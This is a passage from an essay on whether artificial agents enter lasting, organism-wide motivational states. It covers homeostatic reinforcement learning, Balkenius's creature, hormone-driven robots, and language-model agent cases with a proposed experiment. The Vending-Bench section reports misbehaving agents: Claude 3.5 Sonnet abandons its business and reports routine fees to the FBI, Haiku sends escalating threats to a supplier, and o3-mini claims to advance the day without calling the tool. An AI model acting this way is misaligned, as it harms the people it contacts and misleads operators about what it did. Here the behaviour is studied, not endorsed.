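If n and m are both 2, this is straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that food is worth more to a hungrier agent and less to one with another pressing need.

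For example, let n be 4 and m be 2, and suppose a piece of food adds one unit of energy and doesn't affect temperature. The same food then has four different values:

| Condition | Energy deficit | Temperature deviation | Drive before food | Drive after food | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Slightly hungry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hungry and very cold | 3 | 4 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 |

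For the agent in the last row, one unit of warmth would be worth 5.6, about three times as much as the food. Cold makes food less valuable even though nobody programmed temperature to affect feeding. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that animals show this kind of competition between needs.

In the third row, eating leaves the full agent worse off, so it would gain by using up any surplus. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a version that counts only deficits, in which a sated agent gains nothing by moving back toward hunger.

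Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses the taste of food to estimate how much the food will reduce the drive. This would explain why rats learned to press a bar for nutrients delivered to the stomach only when they also tasted something sweet. It could also explain why animals overeat very tasty food, if the taste makes them overestimate the benefit.

The theory also requires agents to discount later rewards. Suppose an agent with a drive of 4 eats at once, which reduces the drive to 0 and earns a reward of 4. Another agent lets its drive rise from 4 to 16 before reducing it to 0. It earns −12 and then 16, which also adds up to 4, although it may nearly have starved. If a reward one step later counts for 90 percent as much, the second agent earns −12 + 0.9 × 16 = 2.4, so eating at once is better. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behavior that earns the most reward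 also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

An agent of this kind can act before it has a need. In an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, a distinctive cue preceded a daily injection of alcohol, which lowered the animals' body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or doing nothing. They learned to raise it, and their temperature also rose above normal when the alcohol stopped. Because they had only these two actions, the simulation tests learning but provides little evidence about how much of a system one need can reorganize.

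The agents take later deviations into account, so they may also accept a worse deviation now. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which moves body temperature away from its usual value but helps the immune system recover. They also describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food, even though they got no reward for movement.

### Is a hunger number enough?

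Reward normally affects what an agent learns, not what it does at that moment. Suppose a designer trains an agent, switches off its learning, and lets its hunger number affect only the reward. The agent will act the same way whether it is full or starving, because hunger changes nothing that determines its actions. It fails the changed-response test, so a number that only reweights reward doesn't reorganize the agent.

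Keramati and Gutkin avoid this problem by having the agent learn about internal and external conditions together. At a fork in a path, for instance, it can learn to go left when it is hungry and right when it is cold. A change in hunger then changes its behavior immediately.

Even so, an agent that learns a separate value for each combination must first experience that combination. The rats that lost sodium for the first time went straight for the salt lever, but such an agent would have no stored value for a shortage it had never experienced. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory in the right direction by describing how the brain might adjust learned values to suit the body's current condition.

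A need also has to affect both what an agent learns to value and how it acts at the time; information about the need alone is not enough. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents each had to regulate their own internal condition. They learned to help a partner when its distress also affected their own condition, but not when they could only observe the partner's condition.

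*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes connecting variables such as energy, heat and mechanical strain to an agent's reward, its choice of actions and how much it explores. These variables would then affect more than reward, but this is a design, not an experimental result.

Hunger makes fruit flies more sensitive to the smell of food and suppresses some of their aversive responses to odors, according to Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*. Hungry flies tend to stay at a patch of food, while sated ones explore more widely. Hunger also affects how flies form and retrieve memories about food.

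A designer might not have to build in each of these effects. If the hunger number enters the same neural network that processes images, training might make the network respond more strongly to pictures of food when the number is high. Researchers could check by recording from the units that respond to food, much as they record from neurons in mice. If those units respond identically at every level of hunger, the need changes the agent's choices but not its perception.

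### Balkenius's artificial creature

Balkenius (1995), in *Natural Intelligence in Artificial Creatures*, designed a complete simulated creature whose needs affect more than just its rewards. The creature has separate modules for activities such as eating and exploring, and a motivational system selects among them. He calls the current selection a "central motivational state".

The phrase resembles Morgan's, but Balkenius takes his drives and incentives from Hull. His state is also narrower than Morgan's, since it represents only the creature's decision about what to do now. "Central" means that the decision affects the whole creature, wherever in the creature it is made. He writes that one part can't search for food while another decides to dance.

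The strength of each motivation depends on need and incentives together:

motivation = (drive + constant) × (internal incentive + external incentive + constant)

Food that the creature can perceive is an external incentive. An open door is an internal incentive if the creature has learned that it leads to food. Apart from the constants, the formula is Bindra's combination of need and cue. The constant in the second bracket keeps a hungry creature slightly motivated when there is no sign of food. If both constants are 0.1 and the drive is 0.9, the creature's motivation is 0.1 with no incentive and 0.9 with an incentive of 0.8.

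In Balkenius's model, the strongest motivation suppresses the others. In a simulation with two goals, strengthening one drive enlarged the area from which the creature approached the matching goal. When Balkenius added competition between the two motivations, the weaker goal stopped having any effect. This is close to what LeDoux means by monopolizing resources.

However, a creature that always follows its strongest need can behave absurdly. If it is slightly more thirsty than hungry, it goes to the water and takes a sip. Now it is slightly more hungry than thirsty, so it sets off for the food, and it spends most of its time walking between the two.

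Balkenius has two remedies. The first is to make incentives grow as the creature approaches a goal, which encourages it to stay there. The second is a hunger unit that keeps itself active through a recurrent connection until a satiety unit switches it off. For example, hunger might switch on at 0.6 and off only at 0.1, so the creature eats a proper meal. A thermostat with separate on and off temperatures works the same way.

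Some researchers had argued that a central motivational state is unnecessary and not very useful in an autonomous agent. Balkenius replies that the problem is instead a decision the agent can't change until it reaches its goal. In his design, the agent keeps reassessing its decisions, so something urgent can still interrupt a meal.

The learning system also receives the motivational state as an input, so it can learn different behavior for different needs. When motivation is weak, the creature chooses more randomly, which makes it explore. Balkenius's evidence comes from simulations of the creature's parts, and he put a consistent design ahead of matching data from animals. He had not yet simulated planning.

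### Simulated hormones

Balkenius's state selects one activity at a time, whereas a hormone can change many parts of a machine to different degrees and fade slowly. *Artificial Hormone Reaction Networks* (2010) describes robots whose sensors release simulated hormones, which spread, decay, react with one another and affect the motors.

The researchers divided a single robot's body into virtual compartments. An obstacle on the left might trigger a hormone in the left compartment that speeds up the left wheel and turns the robot away. The turn weakens as the hormone spreads to the other side. In robots made of several connected modules, hormones spread from module to module, and simulated evolution sets how fast each hormone spreads.

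The effect lasts as long as the hormone does, even after the obstacle is gone. But the hormone fades whether or not the robot has met a need, such as reaching safety. The researchers were mainly interested in controllers that could evolve easily, not in imitating hunger or fear.

Lola Cañamero and colleagues have used simulated hormones for slower changes. In 2017, her group linked a robot's hormone levels to its sensitivity to those hormones, and reported that the robot developed different behavior in different environments. Lee and colleagues describe how a robot with such hormones can come to tolerate larger energy deficits where energy is plentiful. The effect of a given battery level then depends on the robot's history. But this adjustment to a whole environment is more like a change in temperament than a state of hunger, since a single meal wouldn't end it.

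### Signals that reach a whole network

*Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) gives the example of a soccer-playing robot that keeps playing until the game ends or its battery fails. It may play well, but it never stops out of anger or curiosity, because it has only one "state of mind".

Gros proposes to give machines more such states through diffusive control. Like a neuromodulator, a diffusive signal can change how fast units learn and how easily they respond. Gros calls the control neutral if it operates when certain conditions occur, and emotional if the system also has a preferred level of that control. If the preferred level were ten signals a minute, the system would be "bored" at two and "stressed" at thirty. Either state would produce a negative reward, so the system would learn to avoid similar situations.

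The version he and a colleague built was neutral. In their network, groups of units take turns being active even without any input. Each unit can detect whether sensory input or the network's own activity mainly activated it. If it was sensory input, the unit contributes to a control unit. When enough units contribute, the control unit releases a signal that changes the connections from the input. This is how the network learned to match independent patterns in the input with different groups of units.

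This shows that a diffusive signal can guide learning across a network, but the work did not involve a survival need. The emotional version is a proposal, and Gros acknowledges that no direct clinical evidence supports the hypothesis behind it. He also argues that human-level artificial intelligence is probably impossible without such control, mainly because evolution took this route and nobody knows of another. That is weak evidence that no other route exists.

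More recent networks use similar signals. Lee and colleagues describe designs in which an auxiliary network adjusts a main network's connections and activity according to context. This reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. In 2024, Julia Costacurta and colleagues trained recurrent networks in which a small subnetwork continually rescaled the connections of a larger one.

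The effect of such a signal depends on how evenly it amplifies different responses. Suppose the smell of food produces an activity of 0.4 and a flash of light produces 0.5. A signal that doubles both leaves the response to the flash stronger, as with Hull's general drive. A signal that doubles only the response to food raises it to 0.8, making it the stronger of the two. The first signal is more like generalized arousal, and the second is more like Morgan's readiness.

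In most of these networks, the signal depends on the task or the context. Lee and colleagues suggest making it depend on the agent's internal needs instead, so that a hungry agent would use what it already knows and a sated one would explore. They say more research is needed on how to do this in deep networks.

### The six tests applied

| System | Tests it meets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin's agents | Selectivity, priority, changed response, termination | A need changes what they choose but little else |
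| Balkenius's creature | All except breadth, which it meets in part | He simulated the parts in a very simple world |
| Robots in *Artificial Hormone Reaction Networks* | Persistence, changed response; breadth in part | The hormone fades whether or not a need has been met |
| Gros's network, as built | Breadth in part | The signal serves no need |
| Networks with a modulating subnetwork | Breadth, changed response | The signal follows context, not need |

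Balkenius's creature does best on the tests, but partly because he built in several of the properties being tested. When a mouse passes a test, that is evidence of a state researchers can't observe directly. The designer of a machine already knows which number represents hunger, so the only open question is how much of the system it affects.

Experimenters can measure how widely an agent's hunger number affects it, without circular reasoning, by setting the number themselves. They could give a fully charged agent a high hunger number and record what changes in its perception, learning and movement. They could then hold the number at zero while the battery runs down and check whether the same changes still occur. This is equivalent to stimulating neurons in a mouse when there is no threat and silencing them when there is one.

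### Does the agent need a body that can fail?

Lee and colleagues take a functionalist view of internal states. In their account, an artificial agent's internal states must be separate from the environment, relatively stable, and the source of the agent's basic rewards, but they don't have to be inside a biological body.

A stored number can meet all three conditions, but so can the hunger number that affects only reward and leaves a trained agent's behavior unchanged. A functionalist who wants to identify global states should therefore also require the number to have the broad effects hunger has in an animal. If it has those effects, being only a number does not disqualify it on this view.

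Kelkar (2021) extends the idea of regulation much further in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, a proposal without a working system. He treats emotions, goals, habits and even single thoughts as variables with target states. In his account, fear is an expectation of harm whose target is an expectation of safety. But he also counts raising a hand as reaching a temporary target. If every completed action is a form of regulation, we can't use regulation to distinguish a state that organizes the whole agent from an ordinary goal.

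Other researchers think an agent must have something to lose. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft bodies that could be damaged, so that the robots would have to look after themselves. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines vulnerability more exactly, calling a body vulnerable if its decline makes it harder for the agent to take care of it. A starving animal, for instance, becomes too weak to look for food.

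An agent that can die isn't necessarily vulnerable. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) simulated an agent on a grid of nine squares. Its battery held up to 100 units, lost one at each step and gained five when the agent ate food. The agent's chance of surviving a step was highest at 60 units and fell to about 41 percent at 30. Eating a second kind of object halved that chance. The reward was the logarithm of the chance of survival, and Yoshida reports that the agent learned to survive. A low battery made the agent more likely to die, but it didn't make it slower or worse at finding food.

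A programmer could easily make an agent slow down when its battery runs low. Suppose the agent uses one unit of energy per time step, and each piece of food supplies five units and takes five time steps to reach at full speed, so the agent breaks even. If the agent moves at half speed whenever its battery is below 20 units, each trip below that level uses ten units, and the agent loses five units per meal.

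Whether a state reorganizes an agent depends on how it affects the agent's movement, perception or learning, and a shortage in a simulated battery can produce such effects. A functionalist would accept the shortage as real vulnerability within the simulation. Someone who requires a physical body could reply that nothing is lost when the agent dies, since the programmer can restart the program. That may be a good reason to doubt that the shortage matters to the agent, but restarting the program doesn't change the effects the shortage already had.

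A physical body makes broad effects easier to produce. A simulated shortage affects only what the programmer connects to it, while a failing battery may slow a robot's motors and weaken its sensors at the same time. But weaker sensors don't help the robot find a charger. Such widespread effects are more like a seizure than like hunger unless the robot also responds in ways that help it restore its energy.

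## Whether language-model agents enter lasting states while they run

A language-model agent usually has no number that tracks hunger and no simulated hormone, but it can write notes that it later reads. Suppose an agent playing a game finds that its character's health is low and writes that it has to get out at once. The program that runs the agent adds this note to the model's next input. The agent then rushes its character toward an exit, runs into an enemy and writes a more alarmed note. This can continue without anything in the network staying active between steps, because each note helps to produce the next.

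How long the alarm lasts depends on r, the average number of new alarmed notes that each alarmed note leads to before the program drops it from the input. If r is 0.8, ten alarmed notes lead to eight more, those lead to about six, and the alarm dies out after about 50 notes in total. If r is 1.1, ten notes lead to 11, then 12, and the alarm grows until something stops it. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to neurons that excite one another.

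Alarm can pass from one step to the next in at least four ways:

| Carrier | Example | How its influence can end |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The agent's recent alarmed notes | The program drops old text |
| Memory file | A note not to trust a supplier | The agent deletes it or never reads it |
| Summary | "The business is failing" replaces 100 steps of detail | The next summary leaves it out |
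| Environment | The agent has closed an account or angered a supplier | Somebody undoes the damage |

The cycle can also end because a person intervenes or because the agent solves its problem. Only solving the problem resembles how a survival episode ends in LeDoux's account, and even then the agent has to detect that it has solved it.

### Panic in a Pokémon game

The independent developer Joel Zhang built an agent loop that let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a video game in which the player collects creatures and has them fight. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when the creatures' health was low or they had almost run out of moves, the model's written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape the dungeon. The report calls this condition simulated "panic".

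The model's reasoning also seemed to get worse at these times. For stretches of the game, it completely stopped using its pathfinder tool, another copy of Gemini with instructions to plan routes across the map. This happened often enough that viewers of the live stream noticed.

A planned route should be especially useful to a player who wants to escape. In LeDoux's account, an animal in danger more readily performs actions that have helped before, but this agent stopped using one of its most helpful tools. It behaved more like the people Hebb described in fires and floods, most of whom acted less intelligently than usual.

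The evidence is weak, because Google's report gives no counts and describes the decline only as "qualitatively observable". Low health is probably most common in long, difficult dungeons, so the difficulty could explain some of the poor reasoning. The creatures' health also stayed low until the agent healed them, so repeated reminders to heal them are not evidence that the panic outlasted its trigger.

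The agent's mistaken goals in the same game are better evidence of persistence. Zhang's program replaced the record of the agent's actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. If a mistake got into the summaries or the list of goals, it could remain there long after the original text was gone. The agent spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini checked for such errors, but *Gemini 2.5* lists that copy as one of the causes of these fixations. A mistaken goal can therefore last a long time in an agent loop, but it is not a global state.

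### Trouble with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language-model agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered stock from suppliers by email. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes in memory files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run.

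Most of the breakdowns began when an agent read a supplier's expected delivery date and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

In its shortest run, Sonnet sent urgent emails to executives and announced that it was closing the business. When it found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The program kept prompting it to continue its mission, and Sonnet replied that the business was dead, and later that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence. Sonnet never recovered, although it still had $476.

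In a simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without sending the goods. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the delivery. It sent the supplier a demand every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. The simulation generated suppliers' replies, and Haiku complained that this supplier's response was evasive. Haiku's emails may therefore have helped prolong the dispute by prompting more replies for it to complain about.

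One run of Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered. At message 245 it wrote that its business had failed, and at message 970 it was begging for something to do, such as searching for cat videos. It then began to write about itself as a character in a story. At message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, then restocked and made some sales. If the messages from 245 to 970 averaged more than about 41 tokens, the first announcement of failure had already dropped out of the 30,000-token window by message 970. In that case, either the agent's later messages sustained the despair or the agent repeatedly concluded from its situation that it had failed.

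A run of o3-mini suggests that a breakdown can last without alarm. After a similar mistake about a delivery, the model began writing that it was moving to the next day instead of calling the tool that would do so. It continued this way for about 1,300 messages, in quite calm language.

### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (May 2025), a report on its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a very different case. Researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and told them little more than that they were free to do what they liked. In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness"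 appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not trained the model to produce it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role. In one test, an automated auditor tried to provoke dangerous behavior, and the model moved from plans for a criminal network to short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse.

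Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the state as a small bias that grows when a model keeps building on its own output. If each turn were, say, 10 percent more spiritual than the last, the effect would roughly double after 7 turns and be about 17 times as strong after 30. This fits another result in the system card. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the emoji or the silence.

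The explanation doesn't require a need. The two copies were not short of anything, and nothing they could achieve would have completed the episode. In this respect the state is more like a mood than hunger.

A system can also have an attractor without having anything like an emotion. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes earlier work in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased a text, and the results settled into alternating between two forms.

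### Newer models and longer conversations

Newer models have replaced all the models in these cases, so the details may not apply to current agents. The vending-machine test has also changed, with a second version that lasts a simulated year and another in which several agents compete. But *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results alone show little about why agents fail. So a higher average profit would not show that the breakdowns have stopped.

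The subject of conversations between copies of Claude seems to have changed. A third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports in *Section 7* that these conversations most often center on uncertainty instead of consciousness. About 55 percent end in coherent loops, which the summary's *Overview* describes as being about the models' inability to conclude. If the summary is accurate, the newer model still tends toward a recurring end state, but a different one.

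Ko and Geiping found such end states in models other than Claude. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses started out similar to those of other models and moved toward a region characteristic of that model. The distance from each model's region to the nearest other region was greater than the typical spread within the model's own region, with ratios of squared distances between 1.5 and 4.1. The pattern remained when they removed the opposing roles, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated.

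When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew other models toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is good evidence that conversations between models end in predictable ways. But what emerges over 20 turns may be only a characteristic style rather than a lasting state, and the experiment did not involve a trigger or a need.

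*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines how models drift away from their usual assistant character during conversations. Models stayed close to this character when users asked for well-defined tasks or technical explanations, and moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed the models to reflect on their own workings. The study related each user message to the model's internal activity on the following turn, so some of what looks like lasting drift may be a series of separate responses to similar messages.

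In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) report the closest recent parallel to the vending-machine breakdowns. They gave models puzzles and questions and rejected every answer, often simply asking the model to try again. Another model rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn test, the average score for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the last. More than 70 percent of its conversations in that test reached at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

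The researchers also tested whether distressed text alone is enough to sustain the distress. They cut off highly distressed responses 200 tokens before the end, had another model reword them, and gave them to several models to continue. None of the models consistently recovered, even without further rejection from a user.

Training can largely prevent these episodes, though in Gemma it did much less to end one that had already begun. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles to prefer the calm response in each pair. Highly distressed responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, including on other kinds of questions. But when the retrained model had to continue text that was already very distressed, 38 percent of its responses still scored 5 or more for distress.

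Apparent distress was rare in ordinary use even in 2025. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations with an early version of Opus 4 and found signs of distress in 0.55 percent. The most common cause was repeated requests for harmful material, which seemed to turn ordinary refusals into expressions of distress.

### How the agents perform on the six tests

| Case | Tests it supports | Main limitation |
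|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with low health | Selectivity, priority; breadth and changed response in part | The trigger was still present, and it is unclear what ended the panic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the closed business | Persistence, changed response; breadth in part | Its behavior stopped serving the business |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and the late delivery | Persistence; termination in part | It is a single run |
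| Two copies of Opus 4 | Persistence; breadth and priority in part | There was no need to meet |
| Gemma after repeated rejection | Changed response; persistence in part | The number puzzles had no solution, so the need could not be met |

In the clearest example of a changed response, Gemma met the same neutral rejection with mild apologies early in the conversation and sometimes with a breakdown by the eighth turn. Sonnet also came to treat an ordinary $2 fee as theft, but that may only show a false belief. Someone who thinks they have closed an account could reasonably object to further charges without being in any unusual state.

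The two vending-machine runs relevant to termination, meaning whether a state ends once the need is met, had different outcomes. Haiku kept threatening the supplier after its need had been met because it didn't check its stock again. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after it realized its goods had arrived. Animals can make the same kind of mistake as Haiku, since a rat that has reached safety may not know it is safe. To test termination fairly, researchers have to meet the need and make sure the agent receives the information that it has been met.

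In all the cases, the evidence is weakest on breadth. The agents' language, plans and use of tools changed, but these are hard to count as separate effects, because an agent that writes that its business is dead will naturally stop ordering stock. The loss of the pathfinder is more interesting because low health doesn't make a map less useful, but it is also among the least carefully measured results.

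### Patterns, characters and long contexts

At least three other explanations could account for these cases without a global state. The simplest is that the models were continuing a pattern in the text. Language models learn to predict text, and alarmed sentences usually follow other alarmed sentences. The responses that Soligo and colleagues cut off and reworded are good evidence that text can keep distress going by itself. The calm repetition by o3-mini also fits, since any repeated pattern might continue, emotional or not.

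A textual pattern is a weaker explanation for how an episode starts. When Soligo and colleagues gave models only the first 20 tokens of a response, before any emotional language, 6 percent of Gemma's continuations expressed high distress. None from comparable versions of Qwen and OLMo did. The text was the same, so the difference must lie in the models. The researchers trace it to post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant.

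The model might also be acting out a frightened character. Its training data include many stories about desperate business owners and players about to lose, and it could be writing what such a person would write. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this openly when it described itself in the third person, and Sonnet's messages increasingly resembled legal notices. But if acting out a character also changes which tools an agent uses and how well it reasons, the role has some of the effects of a global state. An actor who plays a frightened man can still read a map between scenes, so researchers would need to test whether the model can also still do unrelated tasks when it steps out of the role.

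The remaining possibility is that models get worse at everything as their input gets longer. Backlund and Petersson tested this by comparing when each model's memory filled up with when its sales stopped. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, but with so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75.

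The length of the input may still matter, because in a separate comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents that could see more of their history did worse. But input length doesn't easily explain why Haiku failed within eight days. Pressure doesn't explain every failure either. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

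These explanations can all be true at once. A mistake might lead the model to write like a desperate character, that text could then keep it writing the same way, and a long input might make the mistake harder to find. An experiment therefore has to measure how much each contributes.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers can copy an agent in the middle of a run, which they can't do with a rat. Suppose an agent is exploring a dungeon with a map tool, and its health falls until its notes sound alarmed. The researchers save the run at that point and start many copies from it, divided into groups, with one thing changed in each group. They do the same with a calm run of equal length.

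Five conditions would be enough for a first experiment:

- **Calm run:** health is full and the notes are calm.
- **Alarmed run:** health is low and the notes are left as the agent wrote them.
- **Facts only:** health is low, but another model has rewritten the notes in neutral language, keeping every fact about health, enemies and exits.
- **Words only:** health is full, but the notes contain alarmed phrases that make no false claims about health.
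- **Need met:** the alarmed notes remain, but the game restores the agent's health and reports this clearly.

The researchers then record how often the agent uses its map tool in a maze. In the last condition, they first wait 20 steps to give any state time to end. They also stop some copies of the agent and give them tasks unrelated to the dungeon, such as arithmetic or sorting words, to see whether the alarm affects those too. Using copies keeps the extra tasks from disturbing the main runs.

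All the numbers in the next table are invented. The first five rows give the percentage of mazes in which the agent uses the map. The last row gives how many percentage points lower the agent scores on the unrelated tasks in the alarmed run than in the calm run.

| Measurement | Textual pattern | Frightened character | Long context | Global state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm run | 90 | 90 | 40 | 90 |
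| Alarmed run | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Facts only | 85 | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Words only | 45 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Need met | 45 | 80 | 40 | 85 |
| Points lost on unrelated tasks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

If long inputs alone cause the problem, the calm agent should do as badly as the alarmed one. If the agent is continuing a textual pattern, its use of the map should depend mainly on the wording of the notes. A global state should depend mainly on the agent's health and end once its health is restored.

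Map use alone isn't enough to reliably tell whether a model is in a global state or playing a frightened character, because characters in stories also calm down when they reach safety. The unrelated tasks matter more for this, since a model that is only playing a part in the dungeon should still be able to sort words. With 100 mazes per condition, each in a separate copy, the standard error would be about 4 or 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 45% from 85% but not 80% from 85%.

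A recovery in the facts-only condition would show that the wording of the agent's notes matters, but it would not rule out a real state beyond the textual pattern. The alarmed notes may carry such a state from one step to the next, so rewriting them could end it, much as silencing neurons made mice return to normal sooner. The researchers could edit the transcript, the summaries and the memory files separately to find out which carrier matters most.

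Researchers could test whether the role explains the behavior by asking some alarmed copies to continue as a calm expert while health is still low. If the agent immediately starts using the map again, the character it was playing probably controlled its behavior. If it writes calmly but still neglects the map, the role alone doesn't explain the neglect. Soligo and colleagues found that their retraining reduced signs of negative emotion in Gemma's internal activity as well as in its writing. Similar measurements could show whether the calm expert is calm only in its wording.

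Poor results on the unrelated tasks could still come from general distraction, which a memory test would help to rule out. Before the danger begins, the agent passes equal numbers of exits and paintings. The program then removes their descriptions from the agent's input but leaves them in a file the agent can search. Suppose a calm agent looks up and correctly reports 70 percent of each. If an alarmed agent reports 50 percent of each, it is probably just distracted. But if it reports 85 percent of the exits and 50 percent of the paintings, the danger has changed what it retrieves in a way that serves its need.
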